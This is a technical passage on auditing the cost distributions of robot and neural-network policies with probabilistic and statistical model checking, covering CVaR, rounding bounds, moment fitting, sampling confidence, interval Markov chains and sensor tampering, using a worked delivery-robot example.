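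The program that tracks risk levels gives a different result. Let y be the share of the runs through B that the adversary puts into the worst half. The program has the robot pay 16 if y is below 0.75 and gamble otherwise. The adversary's best choice against this robot is y = 0.75, which gives an average of 14, so the program ranks the lottery above the safe job. But y exists only in the calculation, and a real robot at B has to choose without an adversary to react to. The numbers in the example are exact, so a finer grid would not change the outcome.

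Hau and colleagues find the same failure for entropic value-at-risk, a related measure, but a decomposition does hold for VaR. Their result concerns risk levels and does not affect the budget method, because the run itself determines how much money has been spent. An auditor can check policies from either method by including the budget or risk level in the chain's state. For the lottery, the audit would give a CVaR of 16 and show that the promised 14 is unattainable.

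### Rounding every cost up, then down

When the chain is too large for exact costs or the costs are not whole numbers, an auditor can still get a verdict that is never wrong. The auditor computes the distribution twice, first with every step cost rounded up to a multiple of the stride, then with every step cost rounded down. All totals then fall on the grid, so neither computation needs the usual projection, which splits each cost between two neighbouring atoms and so introduces errors in both directions.

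The first computation never underestimates a run's cost and the second never overestimates it, so the true probability of exceeding a limit lies between the two computed probabilities. The policy passes if both probabilities meet the requirement and fails if both violate it. If only one meets it, the audit is inconclusive. These bounds also account for the undecided mass of the forward computation if the auditor assigns the runs in it infinite cost in the first computation and their cost so far in the second. The first computation must also treat any cost beyond the end of the grid as infinite.

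For the short road, again from the pick-up point:

| Stride | Cost of 21 or more (limit 1%) | Cost above 5 (limit 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 to 8.8%: undecided | 5% to 100%: undecided |
| 5 | 0 to 5.2%: undecided | 5% to 24%: undecided |
| 2 | 0 to 5.0%: undecided | 5% to 8.8%: pass |
| 1 | 5.0%: fail | 5.0%: pass |

At a stride of 10, the usual projection gave two wrong verdicts, but now both requirements are left undecided. At a stride of 2, the second requirement passes. The first stays undecided until the stride is 1, because rounding down turns each attempt's cost of 1 into 0, and the ditch then costs 20 instead of 21.

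The guaranteed bounds widen as the number of steps grows. In the corridor of 100 cells that cost 1 each, the true cost is 100, but with a stride of 10, always rounding down gives a total of 0 and always rounding up gives 1,000. The usual projection gave the correct mean, with a standard deviation of 30. Its errors partly cancel from step to step, whereas one-sided errors all add up.

The method is most useful when step costs are much larger than the stride. Consider a mission of 50 stages, where a coin flip at each stage determines whether a fifteen-digit cost is added. An exact table can need more than 10¹⁵ entries. With a stride of 10¹², about 50,000 entries are enough, and the exact and approximate totals for any run differ by at most 50 strides, or 0.1% of the largest possible cost. The audit is then undecided only if the probability near the limit is large enough to change the result.

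*Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* contains the rounding-up half of this construction, but only as a step in a proof. If δ is the stride and T is the number of steps in a run, the rounded total exceeds the true total by between 0 and Tδ. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the excess reaches e is at most E(T) · δ / e.

### Fitting a curve to the moments

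The method that *Robust Probabilistic Model Checking with Continuous Reward Domains* proposes for practical use avoids grids. It first computes the moments of the cost, which works for any real-valued step costs. If u_k(s) is the mean of the kth power of the cost from state s, then

u_k(s) = r(s)ᵏ + Σᵢ (k choose i) · r(s)ᵏ⁻ⁱ · Σ P(s, s′) · uᵢ(s′),

where i runs from 1 to k and u is 0 once the mission is complete. (The paper prints the sum from 0 to k − 1, which for k = 1 would give twice the cost of the step.)

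An optimiser then fits a mixture of Erlang distributions to the computed moments. Its objective also favours higher entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, to avoid adding features that the moments don't support. Most of the experiments used three components and matched three moments.

The paper compares the results with a million simulated runs per model. Its measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For an audit this is the right measure, because it is the largest error at any threshold. The histograms come from the method of Elsayed-Aly and colleagues:

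| Model | States | Histogram | Erlang mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 396 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| Betting game | 891 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Treasure hunt | 1,756 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Herman's protocol | 2,048 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Leader election | 1,050 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Drone flight, continuous costs | 13 | – | 0.05 |
| Investor, continuous costs | 2,899 | – | 0.17 |

The comparison probably understates how accurate histograms can be. The betting game's costs need no rounding on a grid with a stride of 0.5, so a gap of 0.16 suggests that the grid used was much coarser. The paper doesn't give the number of bins. The leader election, whose costs are whole numbers up to 10, shows how well a histogram does when every cost has its own atom.

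The errors in both columns are too large to verify strict requirements. With an error of 0.05, the smallest in the Erlang column, an auditor could not prove that at most 1% of runs exceed a limit, whatever the computed probability. The auditor could only prove a violation, and only if the computed probability were above 6%.

More moments and components helped, but not reliably. For the investor model, the distance fell from 0.17 with three moments and three components to 0.07 with four moments and six components. With three moments, however, going from eight components to nine raised the distance from 0.14 to 0.21. A larger mixture can always reproduce a smaller one, so the optimiser caused this increase by stopping at a poor local solution. All these fits took less than five seconds. The shapes of the Erlang distributions also mattered. With five moments and six components, the distance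 was 0.16 for shapes of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and 0.07 for powers of 3.

### What the error bound covers

The paper claims a "theoretically bounded error", but its three theorems are about limits. The first shows that a chain with rounded costs approaches the true distribution as the stride shrinks. The second replaces each step's fixed length with a random one whose variability goes to zero. The third shows that mixtures of infinitely many Erlang components approach any distribution of a positive variable as the components become narrower. Together they show that good approximations exist, but they give no error bound for a three-component mixture that an optimiser has fitted to three moments.

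The fitting algorithm takes an "error bound" ε as input but uses it only to decide when to stop, which it does once the objective changes by less than ε between rounds. In the experiments, the curves start at one standard deviation below the mean, so they assign a probability of 0 to lower costs even if such costs occur.

Even the first theorem is too strong. It states that some stride makes the error small at every cost simultaneously, but its proof establishes convergence only at costs where the true distribution has no jump. If a mission costs 1 or √2 with equal probability, no stride divides both numbers, so at least one is always rounded up. At exactly that cost, the rounded cumulative probability is too low by 0.5, however small the stride. In an audit, the cost limit commonly equals a possible total cost, so this error can occur at the limit being checked.

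Inequalities such as Cantelli's can give a guaranteed verdict from the moments alone, so the algorithm can apply them before it fits a curve. For the drone flight, the mean energy use is 7.51 and the standard deviation is 4.91. The paper's three-moment version of the inequality shows that at least 68% of flights use no more than 15 units. (The ordinary two-moment version gives 70%.) The drone is therefore certain to meet a requirement of 65%. If the requirement is 80%, the inequality is inconclusive, and the drone passes according to the fitted curve, but without a guarantee.

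## When the transition probabilities are estimated or only sampled

An exact computation gives exact results for the model, which may differ from the real system. A probability such as the delivery model's 0.04 for falling into the ditch is usually estimated by counting falls, and the estimate can be wrong. Other systems have a trustworthy model, but its Markov chain is too large to build. In both cases the auditor works from a finite sample, so the verdict holds only with a certain level of confidence.

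### Checking by simulation

Statistical model checking replaces the forward computation with simulated runs. A program starts the robot at the depot, asks the policy for an action, draws the next state at random, adds the cost and continues until the mission is complete or has become impossible. After k independent runs, let F̂(x) be the share of runs that cost at most x. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

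|F̂(x) − F(x)| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2k) ) for every x at once.

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, k has to be about 18,500, regardless of the size of the chain. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for a single probability, requires the same number of runs for one threshold, so covering the whole curve takes no more runs than Hoeffding's inequality requires for one point on it.

*Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) builds the inequality into a simulator called modes. The simulator computes every measure from the same band around F̂, so an auditor can report several measures at once without lowering the confidence. One test model, a coupon-collecting problem, has 17 billion states. After 1,000 runs, the simulator put the 0.3-quantile of the number of draws between 10 and 11. It estimated the mean at 12.9, with an interval from 11.82 to infinity.

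Simulation makes sense only when the chain can't be built, because reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many runs. Getting the error down to 10⁻⁵ takes about 18 billion runs, whereas the forward computation reaches that tolerance for the short road in nine passes over a four-state chain.

The confidence is also easy to get wrong. According to *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024), many tools use statistical methods that give incorrect results more often than their stated confidence level allows. This can happen with the textbook 95% interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the share of the k runs that end in the ditch. If no run does, the interval shrinks to exactly 0.

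Another mistake is to keep adding runs until the verdict is clear. Each check of the data adds another chance of error. To avoid this, Budde and colleagues' 2025 paper checks the data only at planned stages and divides δ among them. Stage i uses n · i² runs in total and an error probability of δ/2ⁱ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the band extends 0.047 to either side after 1,000 runs and 0.025 after 4,000. If about 5% of the runs cost more than 20, the short road fails the 1% limit at the second stage.

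When the probability is small, some intervals for a single threshold are much better than the DKW band. One is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every probability under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. If 5 of 100 runs end in the ditch, this interval is 1.6% to 11.3%, which is already enough to fail the short road.

### Rare events and costly ones

An event with a probability of 0.0001 per run has about a 37% chance of never occurring in 10,000 runs, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To show at 95% confidence that its probability is no higher than 0.0001, an auditor needs about 30,000 runs without an occurrence. With the DKW band, the auditor would need 184 million runs, because the band has the same width across the whole distribution.

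Rare-event simulation can reduce the number of runs needed. One variant, importance splitting, copies runs that have come close to the event and gives each copy a smaller weight. Suppose the robot reaches a failure only by passing through four stages, each with probability 0.1. The overall probability is 0.0001, but a thousand partial runs per stage are enough to estimate each factor well. The modes simulator supports rare-event methods. These methods need a sensible measure of how close a run is to the event, and an unforeseen failure may not have one.

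VaR has the same difficulty here as under truncation. With 18,500 runs on the short road, the interval for the VaR at level 0.95 typically extends from 4 to 22, and more runs may not narrow it. In an example from Budde and colleagues, a variable equals 1 or 2 with probability ½ each. Its median is 1, but a valid upper bound from samples stays at 2 however many samples are drawn.

CVaR has a worse problem. Within the DKW band, 1% of the probability may lie at any cost, however high, without contradicting the sample. An upper bound on the average of the worst outcomes therefore requires a known ceiling b that no run can exceed, as *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) states in its theorem. (Budde and colleagues need no ceiling for CVaR, but they average over the lowest outcomes, which suits rewards. For costs, the dangerous outcomes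 are at the other end.)

If the sample reproduces the short road's true distribution, the upper bound on the CVaR at level 0.95 is 0.2b + 17.85, where b is the ceiling on a delivery's cost. The bound is 37.85 for a ceiling of 100 and 217.85 for a ceiling of 1,000, while the true CVaR is 22.25. Costs on the short road have no ceiling, but a company could create one by having a van take over once a delivery has cost 100. The audit would then cover the robot and the van together.

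A ceiling on the cost is necessary because a sample can easily miss a rare event that greatly changes the CVaR. The robot has a one-in-a-million chance of getting stuck, at an expected cost of a billion. A sample of 18,500 runs misses this event 98% of the time, yet the event raises the CVaR at level 0.95 by about 20,000.

*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) instead assumes that the cost is sub-Gaussian or sub-exponential, two precise conditions on how quickly high costs become rare. The short road meets the weaker, sub-exponential condition, because each further return has probability 0.2. But the constants in the bounds depend on the cost's probability density. An auditor rarely knows this density, and whole-number costs do not have one. The sample also cannot confirm the assumption about the tail, because it has the fewest points there.

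### Simulating a neural policy

The application to neural networks dates from 2020, when Gros, Hermanns and colleagues published *Deep Statistical Model Checking*. (Timo Gros is not Dennis Gross, who works on COOL-MC.) They extended the tool modes to query a trained network for an action at every step. If the network picks an action the model does not allow, the run moves to a "stalled" state and stays there. COOL-MC substitutes an allowed action instead, so the two tools can give different results for the same network.

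The longer version, *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022), tests the method on Racetrack, a game in which a car accelerates or brakes on a grid and must reach the goal without hitting a wall. The road is slippery, so each change of speed fails with probability 0.2. The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. For every cell of the map, the simulator estimated the probability of a crash or of reaching the goal to within 0.01 at 95% confidence. This confidence applies to each cell separately, so on a map with hundreds of cells, some estimates may be off by more than 0.01.

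On a small track the crash probability was mostly below 0.1, but on two larger ones it exceeded 0.5 over significant parts of the map. The maps also revealed faults that the training figures concealed:

- Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes, the average return on one track rose slightly. In an area near the start, however, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25.
- On a ring-shaped track, a network that always trained from the starting line had found the bottom route first and never learned the top one.
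- With a failure probability of 0.5 instead of 0.2, one network matched the best possible policy only near the goal.

The largest model had almost 150 million states. The number of runs per cell hardly rose with the size of the map, although each run took longer. It depended more on the policy, because a car that nearly always crashes or nearly always arrives needs fewer runs than one that crashes half the time. Each call to the network took between 1 and 4 milliseconds, but the scalability study still used 158,377 processing hours because it covered every cell for many networks and map sizes.

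Later work uses these estimates to train a network more in the regions where it performs badly. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) also lists MoGym, a toolbox that combines training and checking, and notes that the main restriction is the need for a formal model of the problem that a program can execute, though the network can be a black box. *Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applied statistical model checking to learned controllers for physical systems, including a two-legged robot and a magnet that levitates an object.

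Gros and colleagues estimated probabilities of events, not costs. The 2025 work on quantiles extends the same simulator, so a similar audit of a neural policy's cost distribution seems feasible, except that an upper bound for CVaR is missing.

### Twenty falls in five hundred attempts

More simulated runs cannot correct a wrong probability in the model, so the auditor must also check how well the data support it. Suppose the 0.04 probability of falling into the ditch was estimated from 20 falls in 500 attempts at the short road. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the true probability q is 0.0246 to 0.0611. Suppose also, for now, that the probability of returning to the pick-up point is known to be 0.2, so any increase in q lowers the probability of going directly to the drop-off by the same amount. The chance of ever falling in is then q/0.8, with an interval of 3.1% to 7.6%.

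This formula is a small example of parametric model checking, in which the checker treats an unknown probability as a symbol and returns an expression that anyone can evaluate later. A larger q can only raise the costs of deliveries here, so the ends of the interval for q give the ends of the interval for every measure:

| Measure | At q = 0.0246 | At q = 0.04 | At q = 0.0611 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(X > 20) | 3.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
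| Mean | 2.86 | 3.25 | 3.78 |
| VaR at 0.95 | 4 | 22 | 22 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 15.4 | 22.25 | 22.4 |

For every q in the interval, the short road fails the 1% limit and its mean stays below the long road's mean of 4. The audit would be undecided if the limit on P(X > 20) were 6%.

The CVaR is lopsided because, at q = 0.04, runs through the ditch make up all of the worst 5%. More falls change only which of these runs are counted. With fewer falls, ordinary deliveries with a cost of 4 or 5 enter the worst 5% and lower the average.

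The forward computation's error can be as small as 10⁻⁵, but the error from counting is about two percentage points, or two thousand times as large, so a smaller tolerance is pointless here. Four times as many attempts would roughly halve the width of the interval.

Prior knowledge can also narrow the interval. In Bayesian inference, the auditor starts with a probability distribution for q and updates it with the data. If experience on similar roads is counted as equivalent to 40 falls in 1,000 attempts, the combined 95% interval runs from about 3.1% to 5.0% per attempt. This is much narrower, but it depends on the other roads really being similar.

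### Interval Markov chains

Usually several probabilities are uncertain at once. An interval Markov chain gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. It represents all Markov chains whose probabilities lie within these bounds and add up to 1 in every state, and the checker computes the best and worst result over all of them.

Suppose 100 of the 500 attempts ended back at the pick-up point. To be 95% sure that both intervals contain the true probabilities, the auditor can compute each at 97.5% confidence. The interval is then 0.161 to 0.243 for the probability of ending back at the pick-up point, and 0.023 to 0.064 for the probability of ending in the ditch. The probability of reaching the drop-off is one minus the sum of the other two.

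To find the worst chance of ever falling in, the checker ranks the next states by how bad they are. The ditch comes first, the pick-up point second and the drop-off last. Each state starts with the smallest probability that the bounds allow. The checker then gives the remaining probability to the worst state until it reaches its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on. If p is the chance of falling in from the pick-up point, the worst case satisfies

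p = 0.0643 + 0.2433 p,

so p is about 8.5%. In a larger model the ranking depends on values that the checker does not yet know, so it repeats these two steps as in ordinary value iteration.

| Measure | Only the ditch probability uncertain | Both probabilities uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| P(X > 20) | 3.1% to 7.6% | 2.7% to 8.5% |
| Mean | 2.86 to 3.78 | 2.74 to 4.02 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | 15.4 to 22.4 | 14.0 to 22.5 |

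The short road still fails the 1% limit. But its mean may now exceed 4, so the data no longer show which road has the lower mean.

For the whole cost distribution, let F⁻(s, i) be a lower bound on the probability of finishing from s at a cost of at most i. The earlier computation by cost levels becomes

F⁻(s, i) = min Σ p(s′) · F⁻(s′, i − r(s)),

where the minimum covers all distributions p within the bounds for s. The true F is never below F⁻, and a lower curve means higher costs, so the VaR and CVaR of F⁻ are upper bounds on the true ones. In the delivery problem, one chain is the worst at every cost level. Larger models may need a different worst chain for each level, and then F⁻ can be more pessimistic than any single chain.

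The intervals also widen as the number of estimated probabilities grows, because the intervals must all be correct at once. With 1,000 probabilities and an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have only a 0.00005 chance of being wrong, which makes it about twice as wide as a single 95% interval.

### Models learned from data

Real systems often need several models, with the output of one used as a parameter of another. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called ULTIMATE for such collections of models. It estimates unknown parameters from logs, test data and expert knowledge, using either Bayesian inference or methods that rely on the data alone.

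The running example is a robot arm that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds, based on its speed and reliability in tests. Another gives the accuracy with which a camera system recognises whether the person is comfortable. A third model uses both results to determine whether the robot dresses the person quickly or slowly. A fourth sets how often the camera system uses a fast classifier rather than a slower, more accurate one. This frequency and the system's accuracy depend on each other, so the framework has to solve the second and fourth models together.

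An auditor of such a collection has to trace the uncertainty along the same path. If tests of the arm leave its success rate uncertain by five percentage points, using a single best estimate in the dressing model would hide that uncertainty. Running the final check at both ends of the interval would show whether the uncertainty changes the result.

The states can also come from data. Dong, Zhao and Huang (2021), in *Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, recorded runs of a wheeled robot with a learned policy and sorted each moment by the distance to the nearest obstacle: more than three metres, two to three, one to two, and so on, down to a crash. They estimated the probability of moving from one level to another as the number of such moves divided by the total number of moves from the first level. The resulting chain has only a handful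 of states, however complex the network and its surroundings are.

A chain of this kind can give a wrong cost distribution even with unlimited data. For example, suppose a robot passes every obstacle in the same way, coming within three metres, then within two, then moving back out. Half of its moves from the two-to-three-metre band lead inwards and half lead outwards, so the estimated chain gives each direction probability ½ every time the robot is in that band. If each approach to within two metres adds a cost of 10, the real robot's cost is exactly 10 per obstacle. In the chain, the cost is 0 with probability ½, 10 with probability ¼, 20 with probability ⅛, and so on, although the mean is still 10. Adding the robot's direction of travel to the state would fix the problem, but the auditor first has to notice that something is missing.

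### Continuous states

A robot's position, speed and battery charge are real numbers, so the policy can reach infinitely many states and the builder never finishes constructing the chain. Simulation still works if a model exists. Two other approaches replace the continuous system with a finite one and bound the difference between the two.

Abstraction groups the states into regions. Suppose a network takes the short road with a probability that rises steadily from 0.1 on a full battery to 0.3 on a half-full one, and that the charge hardly changes during a delivery. If all these charge levels form one region, the checker can use only the bounds 0.1 and 0.3. The chance of ending up in the ditch is then between 0.41% and 1.28%, so the checker can't determine whether the policy meets a limit of 1%. If the region is split at 75% charge, the chance above that level is at most 0.83%, and the policy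 meets the limit there. Below 75%, the chance is between 0.83% and 1.28%, so the checker has to split that region again.

Bacci and Parker developed methods of this type in 2020 and 2022. As Gross and Spieker describe them, the 2020 method, MOSAIC, builds a finite MDP from the regions and looks for starting conditions from which the policy is safe for a fixed number of steps. The 2022 method handles policies that choose actions at random. It uses intervals, as in the battery example, and refines the regions with the help of sampling. To find out what a network can do within a region, the program translates it into equations and inequalities and solves an optimisation problem. The size of that problem depends on the network, and Gross and Spieker say these methods do not scale well to many layers and neurons.

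Distillation avoids analysing the original network by learning a replacement. In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023) observe a trained policy and learn a mapping from continuous states to finitely many discrete states, a small MDP on these discrete states, and a new policy for that MDP. The environment may be unknown, as long as the program can collect runs in it.

Two losses measure how well the small model fits. L_R is the average difference between the real reward of a step and the model's reward. L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the real distribution over next states, after encoding, and the model's. With a discount factor γ, the average behavioural distance between a real state and its discrete counterpart is at most

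(L_R + γ · L_P) / (1 − γ).

This distance bounds the difference in discounted probabilities. For expected discounted rewards, the bound is larger by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). Both losses can be estimated from samples with a stated confidence.

The bound is useful only when the losses are very small. With γ = 0.99 and losses of 0.001 each, it is about 0.2, which is too large to check a limit of 1%. Because it is an average, it can also hide rare errors. Suppose the delivery robot starts again at the depot after each delivery, and a distilled model replaces every fall into the ditch with a return to the depot. If the distance between any two states is 1, L_P is only about 0.02, even though the model omits the one event that matters. Delgrange and colleagues also give a bound for two individual states that share a code, but it grows as the states become rarer.

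| | Abstraction | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | A known model of the environment | Runs in the environment |
| Policy that the guarantee covers | The original network | The replacement |
| Guarantee | Bounds on the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps, for whole regions of starting states | Bound on the average gap in discounted probabilities and expected rewards |
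| Computing effort | Rises steeply with layers and neurons | Training a second model, up to ten times faster than with the team's previous method |

Neither guarantee covers the full distribution of cost, but abstraction could bound it one threshold at a time. If the state includes the cost so far, "the total exceeds 20 within 50 steps" is an ordinary failure event whose probability the method can bound. Including the cost adds another dimension to divide into regions. Distillation can't do the same for mission costs, because its bound becomes infinite without discounting. An auditor can still compute the small model's cost distribution exactly, but the result applies only to that model.

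A company that relies on the distillation guarantee must deploy the replacement policy. Delgrange and colleagues report that the replacements recover the original policies' performance and sometimes exceed it.

### Tampered observations

A policy acts on what its sensors report, which may differ from the true state. If the error is a fixed function of the state, the policy and the error together form another fixed policy. Suppose the delivery robot takes the long road unless a sign reads "short road open", and somebody paints that message on the sign. The robot now always takes the short road, so its chain is the short-road chain, with a 5% chance of going into the ditch. To check this case, the builder only has to alter each observation before passing it to the network. Gross and colleagues used model checking in a similar way in 2022 to study attacks on learned policies.

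Random errors turn a deterministic policy into one that chooses at random. If the robot misreads the sign with probability 0.22, independently each time, it takes the short road with that probability at each visit and ends up in the ditch in 0.92% of deliveries, which is within the 1% limit. But suppose the cause is a dirty lens, which spoils either every reading in a delivery or none. If 22% of deliveries start with a dirty lens, the chance of ending up in the ditch is 0.22 × 5% = 1.1%, and the policy fails. The state therefore has to include the condition of the lens.

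Dong and colleagues vary the sensor noise. They add normally distributed errors of a chosen size to the readings, estimate a new chain for each size and see how the results change. This helps to judge whether a robot that is dependable in the laboratory will remain dependable where sensor readings are noisier.

An attacker who chooses the errors during the run is harder to handle, because there is no longer a single chain. The attacker's options become the actions of an MDP, and the checker finds the highest probability of failure over all ways of choosing among them. If the attacker can mislead the long-road robot once per delivery, the highest probability of ending in the ditch is 4%, and with no limit it is 5%. The hard part is listing every action that the attacker can provoke. The builder can try every reading if there are only a few discrete ones, but when readings are continuous, a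 sample may miss one that provokes a harmful action, so a guarantee again requires analyzing the network itself.

This analysis covers only attacks that can be represented in the model. Somebody who pours water on the short road on a freezing night changes the probability of ending up in the ditch without touching the sensors. The chain still has that probability as 0.04, so every check of it will give the same result as before.
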